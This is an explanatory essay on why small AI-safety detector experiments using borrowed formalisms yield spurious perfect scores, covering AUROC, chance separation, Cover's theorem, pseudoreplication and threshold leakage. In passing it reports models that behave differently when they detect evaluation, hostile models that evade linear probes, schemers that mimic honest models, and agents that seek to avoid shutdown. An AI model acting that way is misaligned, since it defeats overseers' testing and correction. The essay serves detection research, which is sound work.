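# Why unusual mathematical formalisms produce spurious results in small AI safety experiments

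## What these detectors measure and when a result counts as spurious

AI safety researchers sometimes borrow a mathematical framework from another field, such as quantum theory, topology or integrated information theory, to tell dangerous AI systems from harmless ones. In a typical report, the researcher builds two kinds of simple AI agent, computes a new measure on each, and finds that it separates them with 100% accuracy. The test is often a toy task, a small artificial setting in which the experimenter knows the right answers because they built both kinds of agent. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (Altman, 2026) reported 100% accuracy on a ten-by-ten grid for the Unified Continuation-Interest Protocol, a quantum-inspired detector meant to separate agents whose goal is survival from agents that survive only because survival earns reward.

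Some results of this kind are valid, but in others the quantum theory or the topology contributes nothing to the result. A reader can't distinguish the two from the headline figure alone, because it is the same in both cases.

### How a detector experiment runs

A detector is a procedure that turns data about an AI system into a single number, the score. The data may be a record of what the system did or a neural network's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers. A formalism-based detector computes the score using a mathematical framework taken from another field.

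To test a detector, the experimenter needs cases with known answers. Half might be agents built to pursue their own survival (the positives, which the detector should flag) and half might be agents built to collect reward (the negatives). The experimenter computes a score for each case and chooses a threshold above which the detector flags it. Accuracy is the share of all cases classified correctly, and the false-positive rate is the share of negatives flagged. A threshold chosen to suit one batch of cases tends to perform better on that batch than on any other, so careful experimenters measure performance only on held-out data, which they don't use to build or tune the detector.

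Accuracy and the false-positive rate depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it is the chance that a randomly picked positive scores above a randomly picked negative, with a tie counting as half, so AUROC measures only ranking. An AUROC of 1 means that every positive scores above every negative. A detector that assigns scores at random averages 0.5.

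Suppose a detector meant to identify survival-seeking agents gives three survival-seekers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three reward-seekers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it correctly flags two of the survival-seekers and wrongly flags one reward-seeker, so its accuracy is 4 out of 6, or 67%, and its false-positive rate is 1 in 3. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false positive and keeps both correct detections, so accuracy rises to 83% although the detector itself has not improved. The AUROC is the same at any threshold because it is the fraction of pairs, each made up of one survival-seeker and one reward-seeker, in which the survival-seeker scores higher. There are nine such pairs here. The survival-seekers at 0.9 and 0.7 score higher than all three reward-seekers, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two, which makes eight pairs out of nine and an AUROC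 of 0.89.

Now suppose the weakest survival-seeker had scored 0.65 instead of 0.4. This one change raises the AUROC to 1, and a threshold of 0.62 gives 100% accuracy. The original threshold of 0.5 still gives a false alarm, so a perfect AUROC does not guarantee perfect accuracy at a given threshold.

If we put a minus sign in front of each of these last six scores, every survival-seeker scores below every reward-seeker, so the positives win no pairs and the AUROC is 0. The scores still separate the two groups perfectly, and the experimenter only has to raise the alarm below the threshold instead of above it. A useless detector has an AUROC of 0.5. Accuracy can hide this difference. With two classes of equal size and a perfectly reversed ranking, a rule that raises the alarm above the threshold can reach at most 50% accuracy, by flagging every agent or none, which is the same accuracy as coin-flipping.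 One of the simpler methods in Altman's results has 50% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.000.

It is not always obvious beforehand whether a high or a low score should signal a problem. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) proposes a physics-inspired detector of hallucinations, which are false statements that language models produce fluently. It cautions that the sign of the detector's unsupervised score depends on the task, so users must recalibrate it for each one.

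Even an AUROC of 1 means little if the task was easy, so experimenters also run a simpler method, called a baseline, on the same cases. If the agents' average position on the grid also separates the classes perfectly, the more elaborate measure has added nothing to detection. The interesting claim about a formalism-based detector is nearly always that it gets the answer right where simpler methods fail. An error in either the detector's result or the baseline's can make that claim false.

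### The three formalisms

Quantum-inspired detectors rest on the density matrix, a square table of numbers with which physicists describe a system whose exact state is uncertain. Such a table has eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks things along certain special directions. In a density matrix the eigenvalues are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can stand in for probabilities. The von Neumann entropy is the ordinary entropy of those probabilities:

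$$S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

For eigenvalues of 0.7 and 0.3, the two terms are 0.25 and 0.36, so the entropy is 0.61 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Eigenvalues of 1 and 0 give zero entropy, meaning no uncertainty, and two equal eigenvalues give 0.69 nats, the maximum for a two-state system.

Researchers can compute a density matrix and its von Neumann entropy from any table of measurements, without a quantum computer or a quantum system. Dividing the covariance matrix, which describes how the measured quantities vary together, by the total variance gives a matrix that meets every condition for a density matrix. Its von Neumann entropy measures how evenly the variation spreads over independent directions, a property statisticians can describe without physics.

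Some detectors also split the system into two halves and compute the entropy of one half. Physicists call this the entanglement entropy and use it to measure how strongly the halves are entangled, but it measures entanglement only when the whole system is in a pure state, meaning that its total entropy is zero. For example, when two independent fair coins are written as a density matrix, the part that describes one coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum, even though the coins are unrelated.

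Persistent homology starts from a cloud of points. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the activations of language models and describes the usual construction. Any two points closer together than a distance ε are joined, and wherever three points are all joined, the triangle is filled in. As ε grows from zero, clusters merge, and loops form and later fill in. The barcode records each of these features as a bar that runs from the ε where the feature appears (its birth) to the ε where it disappears (its death).

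For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 start as four clusters, each with its own bar. When ε passes 1, the sides of the square appear and join the points into one cluster, so three of the bars end. The sides also enclose a hole, which starts a new bar representing a loop. That bar ends when ε reaches about 1.41, because the diagonals appear and triangles cover the hole. People usually interpret long bars as real structure and short ones as accidents of sampling.

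To turn each barcode into a score, Fay and colleagues computed 41 summary numbers, such as the count of bars and their average length. They discarded those that largely duplicated others and used the rest as inputs to logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier.

Integrated information (Φ) comes from a theory of consciousness, but one can use measures of it without believing the theory. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) explain in *Measuring Integrated Information* that these measures quantify how much more information a whole system generates than the sum of its parts. This is typically information that the system's present state gives about its past state. For example, suppose two switches start in random positions, and each copies the other's last position at every tick. Watching one switch reveals nothing about its own previous position, but watching both reveals the previous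 positions of both exactly. If each switch copied itself instead, the parts would separately provide all the information, and the surplus would be zero. A larger system can be divided into parts in many ways, and the usual convention is to choose the division where the parts depend on one another least.

This idea can be turned into a formula in many ways, so Φ refers to a family of measures. Mediano and colleagues compared five versions, and a sixth related measure, on simulated networks of eight nodes. No two agreed consistently across all the analyses, and one of the best-known versions can be negative, which makes it hard to interpret as an amount of integration. As a control, they also plotted every measure against the overall correlation in the network, a far simpler quantity. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) points out that the computation needed for Φ grows exponentially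 with the number of units, which is one reason researchers try such measures on very small systems.

### Why researchers look for an internal signature

Formalisms from physics and topology attract safety researchers mainly because two systems can behave alike while having different aims. For example, an agent whose goal is to stay switched on and an agent that must stay on to earn its reward will both avoid the off switch.

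Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turned this observation into a formal result. If a system can detect signs that it is being tested and can act on them, no finite set of behavioural tests can uniquely identify its aims. The tests can only narrow the possibilities to a group of aims that would all have produced the same test results. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, so that it complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and behaved differently when the same intent was only implicit. The formal result depends on its assumptions, and Santos-Grueiro states that behavioural tests can still find failures and put bounds on behaviour within the conditions tested.

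Recent experience with large models gives some support to the worry. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) warns that a model that can tell it is being evaluated may change its behaviour in ways that invalidate the measurement. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls such awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", but it also cites work in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

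In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a common argument that only methods which examine a model's internals can help against strategic deception, because a capable enough schemer would behave almost exactly like an honest model. They mainly warn that testing a deception detector requires examples that are definitely deceptive or definitely honest, which they argue the field does not have. For example, a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice is deceptive in a sense, but its wrong answers are probably a conditioned reflex.

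Toy tasks avoid this problem because the experimenter wrote the agents' goals and therefore knows the labels, which is a good reason to start with a gridworld. The problem returns when someone wants to apply the result to systems whose goals nobody wrote.

Methods that look for internal signatures can miss hostile models. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models that behave identically. The "liar" still represents its hostile conduct as harmful and hides it, while the "fanatic" has come to represent hostility as helpful. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's activations, caught the liar but missed the fanatic, which had no inner conflict to detect. Behavioural methods can be more useful than the argument for internal signatures might suggest. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes fine-tuning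 models on invented documents about what a grader and another authority each prefer, then measuring how far the models' conduct followed their beliefs about the grader. Changing those beliefs can distinguish aims that lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary test.

The argument supports formalism-based detectors only if they take internals as their input. If the input is a record of actions, the score is a function of behaviour, however much mathematics the detector applies, and two agents with identical records get identical scores. When such a detector separates two classes, their recorded behaviour must have differed, and one should check whether a simple method would have caught the difference.

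### Noise, trivial features and effects that stay on the toy task

A spurious win is a reported advantage that disappears on new data, or that a simpler quantity explains as well as the formalism does. This definition covers three different situations, and a test that rules out one may be irrelevant to the others.

The effect may be noise. With few agents and enough measures to choose from, the scores will sometimes line up by chance. In the six-agent example, changing one score was enough to raise 0.89 to a perfect 1. Running the same toy task again with new agents and every setting fixed in advance tests for this, because a chance effect will not reliably recur.

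An effect can replicate every time without depending on the formalism. Suppose that agents built to survive sit in a safe corner while agents built for reward walk to the goal. The two classes then differ in position, speed, reward collected and how much their records vary, so nearly any calculation on those records will give different results for them. A von Neumann entropy may well separate the classes every time, but so will the average position. Rerunning the experiment cannot show whether the entropy only reflects a trivial feature like this, so researchers have to compare it with the feature directly.

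Fay and colleagues published such a comparison for their own method. Their topological classifier distinguished normal inputs to a language model from maliciously altered ones with perfect accuracy at all five layers compared. Linear discriminant analysis, a textbook linear classifier, reached 0.995 on the raw activations at the first of those layers and 1.000 at the other four. Fay and colleagues acknowledge that linear methods can also separate these inputs, and they value the topology mainly as a description of what differs. That position is reasonable, but a perfect classification score does little to support a claim about description.

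Finally, an effect may be real and beat every simple baseline, yet occur only in the toy task. Altman's signal, for instance, disappeared when the detector was moved from the grid to a one-dimensional corridor without retraining. Whether such a result is spurious depends on the claim. It may hold for agents on one small grid, but it fails as evidence about how survival-seeking AI systems differ from others. Conventional detectors have similar problems. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, cites earlier findings that detector performance varies with the setting and the type of lie. It also cites critiques of treating a probe's score as direct access to a model's beliefs.

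These failures don't depend on how exotic the mathematics looks, and an unfamiliar formalism is not evidence against a result. Machine learning has borrowed many tools from other fields. Radar engineers, for example, developed the ROC curve, which AUROC summarizes, during the Second World War. Persistent homology also has a decent record. *Learning Global Hypothesis Space for Enhancing Synergistic Reasoning Chain* (2026) lists successful applications in bioinformatics, materials science and the analysis of neural networks.

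A measure related to Φ has passed a more demanding test. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applies integrated information decomposition to attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. The method separates information that the heads hold only jointly from information that they duplicate. The joint information was strongest in the middle layers. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), this pattern is absent from networks with random weights, and disabling the heads that rank high on joint information does disproportionate harm to performance on complex tasks, compared with disabling the redundant ones. A simpler ranking, such as one by depth in the network, might predict the damage equally well, but the same doubt would apply to an everyday measure.

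## How small samples and many choices produce perfect scores

A score unrelated to an agent's goal can still rank every survival-seeker above every reward-seeker by chance. With five agents in each class, this is about as likely as a fair coin landing heads eight times in a row.

### Perfect separation by luck

Imagine giving random scores to five survival-seekers and five reward-seekers, then lining up all ten from the highest score to the lowest. The survival-seekers are equally likely to end up in any five of the ten places. There are 252 ways to choose five places out of ten, and only one of them puts the survival-seekers in the top five, so the chance of perfect separation is 1 in 252. With n agents in each class and no tied scores, the same argument gives

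$$P = \frac{1}{\binom{2n}{n}} = \frac{(n!)^2}{(2n)!}$$

This chance assumes that the experimenter named the direction of separation beforehand. If the experimenter would also accept the reverse ranking, two arrangements count as perfect separation, and the chance doubles to 1 in 126, or 0.8%.

A meaningless score has a 0.8% chance of separating the classes perfectly, and the chance that at least one does so grows with every measure the experimenter tries. With 50 independent attempts, the probability that none separates the classes perfectly is (125/126)^50, or about 0.67, so at least one does about a third of the time. With 87 attempts, the chance rises to about one half.

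| Agents per class | Chance for one random score, either direction | Chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 99.5% |
| 5 | 1 in 126 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 in 92,378 | 0.05% |
| 30 | about 2 in 10^17 | about 1 in 10^15 |

Attempts on the same ten agents are rarely independent. Two versions of an entropy measure will usually rank the agents in a similar order, so trying fifty versions gives fewer than fifty independent chances of a perfect score by luck. But near-perfect scores are easier to reach than perfect ones. With five agents per class, a random score has an AUROC of at least 0.88, in either direction, about 5.6% of the time.

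With thirty cases per class, luck can't plausibly explain a perfect score, because nobody could try enough measures to get one by chance. Altman reports perfect ranking in an experiment with 30 records per class. He also ran a permutation test, which shuffles the class labels many times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a gap at least as large as the real labels do. That share, the p-value, was below 0.001. The two sets of records really did differ, but either the agents' goals or a trivial feature such as position could explain the difference.

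### Why a trained classifier can separate almost anything

The calculation so far assumes that the score does not depend on the labels. A trained classifier builds its score from the labels, and with enough input numbers it can always separate its own training examples.

Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem of 1965 makes this exact. Take p points in N dimensions and assign each to one of two classes. There are 2^p ways to do this, and the theorem counts how many of them a flat boundary through the origin can separate. The points must be in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. The count is then

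$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. If a boundary that produces a separable labeling of the existing points can pass through the new point, shifting it slightly puts the new point in either class, so the old labeling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces only one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a particular point removes one degree of freedom, so C(p, N−1) of the old labelings produce two new ones. This gives C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and repeating the step leads to the formula.

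A line through the origin can separate 8 of the 16 labelings of four points in a plane. A line that doesn't have to pass through the origin has one more degree of freedom, equivalent to an extra dimension, and can separate 14. If the four points are the corners of a square, the line cannot separate the two labelings that give one diagonal pair of corners one label and the other pair the other label.

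When there are no more points than dimensions, the formula gives 2^p, which is every possible labeling of the p points. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on 300 inputs to a language model, using 4,000 activations for each input. If the points are in general position, the probe can separate the inputs perfectly even if their labels were assigned by coin flips. Its training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the activations carry the property of interest.

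As points are added, the share of labelings that a linear boundary can separate drops quite suddenly. Exactly half of all labelings are separable when there are twice as many points as dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a linear boundary can separate nearly every labeling of 150 points but fewer than one in a thousand labelings of 250. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) traces the count of separable labelings to Ludwig Schläfli and states it as the probability that random labels are separable.

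The theorem also applies to formalisms that produce many summary numbers. Fay and colleagues started with 41 topological summaries per input. A linear classifier given that many summaries can separate almost any labeling of 50 inputs, but almost no random labeling of 200.

Real data may be harder to separate than the theorem suggests. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that the general position assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They prove that the number of separable labelings then depends on the dimensions the data span. If the activations for those 300 inputs lay exactly within a 50-dimensional space, almost no random labeling would be separable, and perfect training accuracy would be informative. However, slight variation outside that space can make every labeling separable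 again. Researchers rarely know which case applies, and it is easier to score held-out examples, or to retrain the probe on shuffled labels and see whether it still succeeds, than to find out.

### What thirty correct answers establish

A detector that raises no false alarms on 30 harmless agents could still have a substantial false-positive rate. If the rate were 9.5%, the chance of 30 clean results in a row would be 0.905^30, or about 5%, so 9.5% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate. With only five harmless agents, the bound is 45%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 clean results.

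Surgeons face the same problem when they have not yet seen a particular complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple rule. After n operations without the complication, the risk could still be as high as about 3/n. For n = 30 this gives 10%, close to the exact figure.

The usual formula for an error bar takes the square root of θ(1−θ)/N, where θ is the observed accuracy and N is the number of cases, so a perfect score gives an error bar of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, demonstrate this failure on small language-model benchmarks. They recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that gives reasonable results near 0 and 1. For 30 correct answers out of 30, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%.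 The usual formula also has problems with imperfect scores. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

A detector with a false-positive rate near 10% would be almost useless for rare dangers. If one agent in a thousand were a survival-seeker, a 9.5% rate would produce about 95 false alarms for each survival-seeker caught.

All these bounds assume that the cases are independent draws from the population of interest. In many toy tasks they are not, because the experimenter writes one program for each class and runs it thirty times. Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, explains that measuring one person's height ten times provides only one piece of information about the population, while measuring ten unrelated people provides ten.

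Lazic also gives a numerical example with two rats, each measured ten times, from a population whose true average is 50. Treating the twenty readings as independent data points gives a 95% interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true average, and a p-value of less than one in a million. Averaging each rat's readings first gives an interval from −46 to 119 and a p-value of 0.287. A researcher can learn very little about a population from two rats, however many readings each one provides.

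Lazic describes a design in which one rat receives a treatment, another does not, and the researcher examines 100 cells from each. No two rats are identical, so with enough cells the researcher will always find a significant difference, and nothing in the data can show whether the treatment caused it. Altman's gridworld experiment has a similar design, with one scripted agent in each of the two main classes and 30 runs of each agent. The runs show that these two programs differ consistently, but for a claim about survival-seeking agents in general, the sample is only one survival-seeker and one reward-seeker. With n = 1 per class, the formula gives a 1 in 2 chance of perfect separation, or certainty if either direction counts.

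Altman's own conditions for deployment require at least 100 trajectories per class. That would make the estimate for each program more precise, but the number of programs would stay the same. To generalize, an experimenter needs several survival-seekers and several reward-seekers, preferably written by different programmers and using different planning methods.

Pseudoreplication is common even in fields that teach students to avoid it. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, Lazic found it in 12% of papers and suspected it in another 36%. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed animal experiments in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring. Only 22% replicated the correct unit, and 46% had pseudoreplication.

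### Researcher degrees of freedom

Even an honest researcher who tests only one measure can make many of the attempts counted in the table above, because most measures have settings and each combination of settings is another chance to succeed.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. To show how much these choices can distort results, they ran a real experiment and used it to support the impossible conclusion that hearing a song makes people younger. Students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then gave their dates of birth. After the researchers adjusted for fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were almost a year and a half younger than the others, with a p-value of 0.040, which is below the 0.05 threshold psychologists conventionally use for significance.

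Every number in the first version of the report was accurate, but it left out most of the choices Simmons and colleagues had made. They had tested 34 students and used a third song, which they dropped. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants and had not decided in advance when to stop. They had also asked about a dozen other things, including the square root of 100 and the students' political orientation, any of which they might have used in the analysis. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

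"False-Positive Psychology" measured the effect of flexible analysis choices on random data, where every significant result is a false positive. A single fixed analysis gives a false positive 5% of the time. Choosing between two related outcome measures or their average raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding ten more observations per group when the first result was not significant raised it to 7.7% alone. Choosing whether to adjust for a variable such as gender gave 11.7%, and choosing whether to drop one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. Using all four options together produced a significant result in 60.7% of the simulated experiments.

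Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a p-value can be too small even when the researcher ran only one test and never looked for a better one. A p-value describes how often chance alone would produce a result like the one observed, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. If different data would have led to a different analysis, the p-value is too small.

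Gelman and Loken's examples include two studies on women's menstrual cycles that appeared in the same journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, and the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. Both choices are easy to defend, and each team reported a significant result using its own. Gelman and Loken point out that anyone who relies on a p-value has already accepted reasoning about analyses that were never run, though they concede that criticizing researchers on this basis may seem unfair.

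The same thing can easily happen with the sign of a detector. Altman hypothesises that survival-seekers have higher entropy because a survival goal ties the parts of the learned representation closely together. If the entropy had come out lower, a researcher could have explained that result just as naturally by saying that a single overriding goal makes behaviour more orderly.

A borrowed formalism usually requires more choices than a simple baseline. Computing an agent's average position takes little more than a sum and a division. A researcher who wants to compute a von Neumann entropy from the same record must decide how to encode positions and rewards, how large a model to train on them, and how to partition the model's hidden units. Altman's main model has eight hidden units, and there are 70 ways to pick the four whose entropy the detector computes.

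To use persistent homology, a researcher has to choose a measure of distance and a filtration, the rule for the order in which points join up as the scale grows. They also have to set a maximum scale, decide whether to look at clusters, loops or higher-dimensional holes, and choose how to summarize the barcode. For Φ, they have to choose one of several competing measures and a time lag between past and present. There are also 127 ways to split just eight nodes into two groups, although the usual convention settles that choice. Any detector that works on records of behaviour may also need a window length, the number of time steps it analyses together. The researcher can tune the alarm threshold too.

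Three encodings, five partitions and four window lengths make 60 versions of one measure. If the versions were independent, random scores for five agents per class would separate the classes perfectly in at least one version 38% of the time. The versions will be correlated, which lowers the figure but does not remove the problem. In the simulation by Simmons and colleagues, choosing between two outcome measures with a correlation of 0.5 still nearly doubled the rate of false positives.

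Ordinary machine learning methods have settings too, but their users share conventions for choosing them, so an odd choice stands out. Few such conventions exist for a formalism applied to a new kind of problem. In quantum physics, for example, the system under study determines the density matrix, but nothing in physics determines how to turn a walk across a grid into one.

Altman's paper shows how much such choices can affect a result. One of its measures tracks how well the pattern in an agent's record persists from one window of time to the next. Survival-seekers scored 0.195 higher than reward-seekers with 40-step windows, but 0.117 lower with 10-step windows. Altman attributes the reversal to an artifact of short time scales. That may be right, but a reader who saw results for only one window length would not know that the sign of the difference depended on it.

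The main entropy gap between the two classes also varies. It is 0.381 in the headline result and 0.577 in a later run with nominally the same configuration. An experiment with 100 trajectories per class gave 0.241. In a test of different grid sizes, the gap was 0.863 for the standard ten-by-ten grid. In a test of different model sizes, it was 0.0375 for the standard eight hidden units, which is below Altman's pass mark of 0.05. Altman suggests that the amount of training and the number of trajectories explain some of this variation. The gap is positive in all five cases, so its direction seems fairly stable on this grid, but its size varies by a factor of 23.

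### Keeping the best of twenty

Choices can also mislead a whole field when researchers publish what worked and discard the rest. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) simulates this for quantum machine learning, which uses quantum circuits as learning models. In the simulation, 100 researchers each try 20 quantum models, keep the best one, and publish a comparison with a single classical model. The classical models are better on average, with a mean true performance of 0.65 (standard deviation 0.07), compared with 0.55 (standard deviation 0.1) for the quantum models. But the published results average 0.74 for quantum models and 0.65 for classical ones.

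The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 20 quantum models scores on average 0.55 + 1.87 × 0.1, or about 0.74. The classical average stays at 0.65 because nobody selected among classical models. On the same assumptions, a quantum model picked at random would beat a classical one about 21% of the time, but the best of 20 would do so about 84% of the time. If the researchers had also kept the best of 20 classical models, the classical average would have risen to 0.78, again higher than the quantum average.

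How wrong the figure of 0.74 is depends on why the models' scores vary. If some quantum models are much better than others, the winners will do equally well on new data. The published comparisons are then accurate, and the mistake is to conclude that quantum models are generally better. If the scores vary because the test sets are small, the winners were lucky, and their average will fall to 0.55 on new data. Chance can change scores a lot on small toy tasks.

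Bowles and colleagues, in whose own benchmark ordinary classical models performed best, say this bias does not require misconduct. Anyone looking for a good model will discard the bad ones. The same bias arises when a single researcher tries 20 settings of an entropy measure and compares the best with a baseline at its default settings.

### Exploration and fresh samples

Researchers who defend flexible analysis say that nobody can choose the settings of a new measure before seeing how it behaves. Someone applying persistent homology to agents for the first time cannot know which scale is informative, and a rule against looking at the data first would keep them from finding out. The critics largely agree. Gelman and Loken say that in their own applied work "we have learned so much by looking at the data", and that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses in advance.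 Simmons and colleagues also want exploratory research to continue, as long as researchers label it as exploratory or follow it with an exact replication.

Exploratory results mislead readers when they are presented as confirmed. In *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) think most experimental work in their field has this problem. Researchers usually compare methods in papers that introduce a new one, which they know far better than its competitors. Herrmann and colleagues cite work on statistical models of survival times in which any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank depending on the datasets, the metric and how scores were combined.

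A statistical correction for the number of attempts works when that number is known, as in the table of random scores. Simmons and colleagues reject this correction as a general solution because it is usually unclear how many choices contributed to a finding. They are also wary of conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different design, because each new design lets the researcher make those choices again.

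Preregistration removes the need to count how many versions of a score were tried. Before collecting data, the researcher records the whole procedure, including the sample size, settings and predicted direction. A researcher who has already tried many versions can preregister a second experiment that tests only one of them on a fresh sample. If that version is meaningless, it has a 1 in 252 chance of separating five new survival-seekers from five new reward-seekers in the predicted direction.

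Gelman and Loken describe a case in which this step changed the conclusion. The psychologists Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large and statistically significant relationship between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. Before publishing, they repeated the experiment on a large new sample, fixing every decision beforehand. Going by the first result, the second experiment had more than a 99% chance of reaching significance, but its p-value was 0.59.

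Gelman and Loken note that political scientists can't easily gather data on additional wars or financial crises, but a researcher using a toy task can easily generate another thousand gridworld runs. New runs of the same two programs can reveal that a result was due to chance, but testing a claim about survival-seeking agents in general also requires new programs.

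## How choosing the threshold leaks information into the test

Preregistration fixes the threshold before the test. Without it, an experimenter can try every threshold on the test cases, keep the best one, and report its accuracy on those same cases. This is a form of threshold leakage, which means using information from the test data to set the threshold or any other part of the detector. It makes even a meaningless score look better than chance, by an amount we can calculate with probability theory.

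### What a tuned threshold adds to pure noise

When the two classes are the same size, accuracy depends only on the gap between the true-positive rate (TPR, the share of positives flagged) and the false-positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

The best threshold is therefore the one that maximizes this gap. Statisticians call the largest gap the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, and use it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. If the experimenter may also flip the sign of the score, gaps in either direction count, and the largest is the usual two-sided version of D.

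From highest to lowest score, the six agents in the first example are two survival-seekers, a reward-seeker, a survival-seeker and two reward-seekers. As the threshold falls past each agent, the gap rises by 1/3 for a survival-seeker and drops by 1/3 for a reward-seeker. Its largest value is 2/3, so D is 2/3 and the best accuracy is 83%.

If the score is noise, the agents come in random order and the gap follows a random walk that starts and ends at zero. Such a walk nearly always strays some distance from zero along the way, and the experimenter picks the point where it strayed furthest. For large n, with n agents per class, the distribution of D is approximately

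$$P\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}}\,D > x\right) \approx 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}(-1)^{j-1}e^{-2j^2x^2}$$

Integrating this over all positive x gives the average of √(n/2)·D, which is √(π/2)·ln 2, or about 0.869. The average D is therefore about 0.869·√(2/n). That is 0.224 with 30 agents per class, for an accuracy of 61%, and 0.389 with 10 per class, for an accuracy of 69%.

These are large-sample approximations, and they run slightly high for small experiments. Counting all the possible orderings gives the exact averages.

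| Agents per class | Average accuracy of noise, large-sample formula | Average accuracy of noise, exact count |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 73% |
| 10 | 69% | 67% |
| 30 | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | 56% | 56% |

The same score and threshold classify new agents correctly half the time, so any accuracy above 50% in the table comes from leakage. Deciding in advance which class should score higher reduces the leakage a little, and the exact average accuracies fall to 62% with 10 agents per class and 57% with 30.

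Individual results vary around these averages. With 30 agents per class, about 1 in 14 noise scores reaches at least two-thirds accuracy. If a researcher tries 20 independent noise scores, tunes a threshold for each and keeps the best, that score has an even chance of reaching at least 68% accuracy.

However, a tuned threshold can give 100% accuracy only if the score already separates the classes perfectly, and with 30 agents per class that practically never happens by luck. Threshold leakage mostly inflates middling results, such as an accuracy of 65% or 70% that a paper presents as a weak but real signal.

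A threshold that perfectly separates the two groups in an experiment may do worse on new cases. Suppose the experimenter sets it just above the highest of n harmless scores. A new harmless agent from the same source has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring higher than all of them, because each of the n + 1 agents is equally likely to be the highest. The expected false-positive rate is about 3% with 30 harmless agents and 9% with 10, even though the original experiment had no false positives.

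### Rules with several cut-offs

Some detectors, such as Altman's four-threshold rule, raise an alarm only when several measures each pass their own cut-off. With 60 agents, one cut-off has 61 distinguishable positions, so four cut-offs have 61^4 combinations, or almost 14 million. Tuning the cut-offs on the test data amounts to searching through all of these combinations.

A crude procedure shows how much such a search can gain from noise. It scores ten survival-seekers and ten reward-seekers on several independent random measures. For each measure, it sets the cut-off just beyond the most extreme survival-seeker, at whichever end excludes more reward-seekers. Every survival-seeker passes, and each measure excludes an average of 1.5 reward-seekers by chance.

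Four measures exclude 4.9 of the ten reward-seekers on average, which gives an accuracy of 74%. Twenty measures give 98%. A full search over all the cut-offs would give at least as high an accuracy. Larger samples also make these spurious accuracies much lower, and with 30 agents per class the same recipe gives 60% for four measures and 84% for twenty. All of these rules perform at chance on new agents.

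Combining criteria can help because an agent that wrongly passes one may fail another. But each extra cut-off also adds a chance of missing a real survival-seeker. If each cut-off is set just below the lowest score among 30 known survival-seekers, a new survival-seeker has a 1 in 31 chance of falling below any given cut-off. With four cut-offs, its chance of failing at least one is up to 13%.

### How large the bias is in medical tests

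Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades, because many diagnostic tests produce a number and someone has to decide which values count as positive. They call the true-positive rate (TPR) sensitivity, and one minus the false-positive rate (FPR) specificity. They usually pick the cut-off that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or equivalently TPR − FPR.

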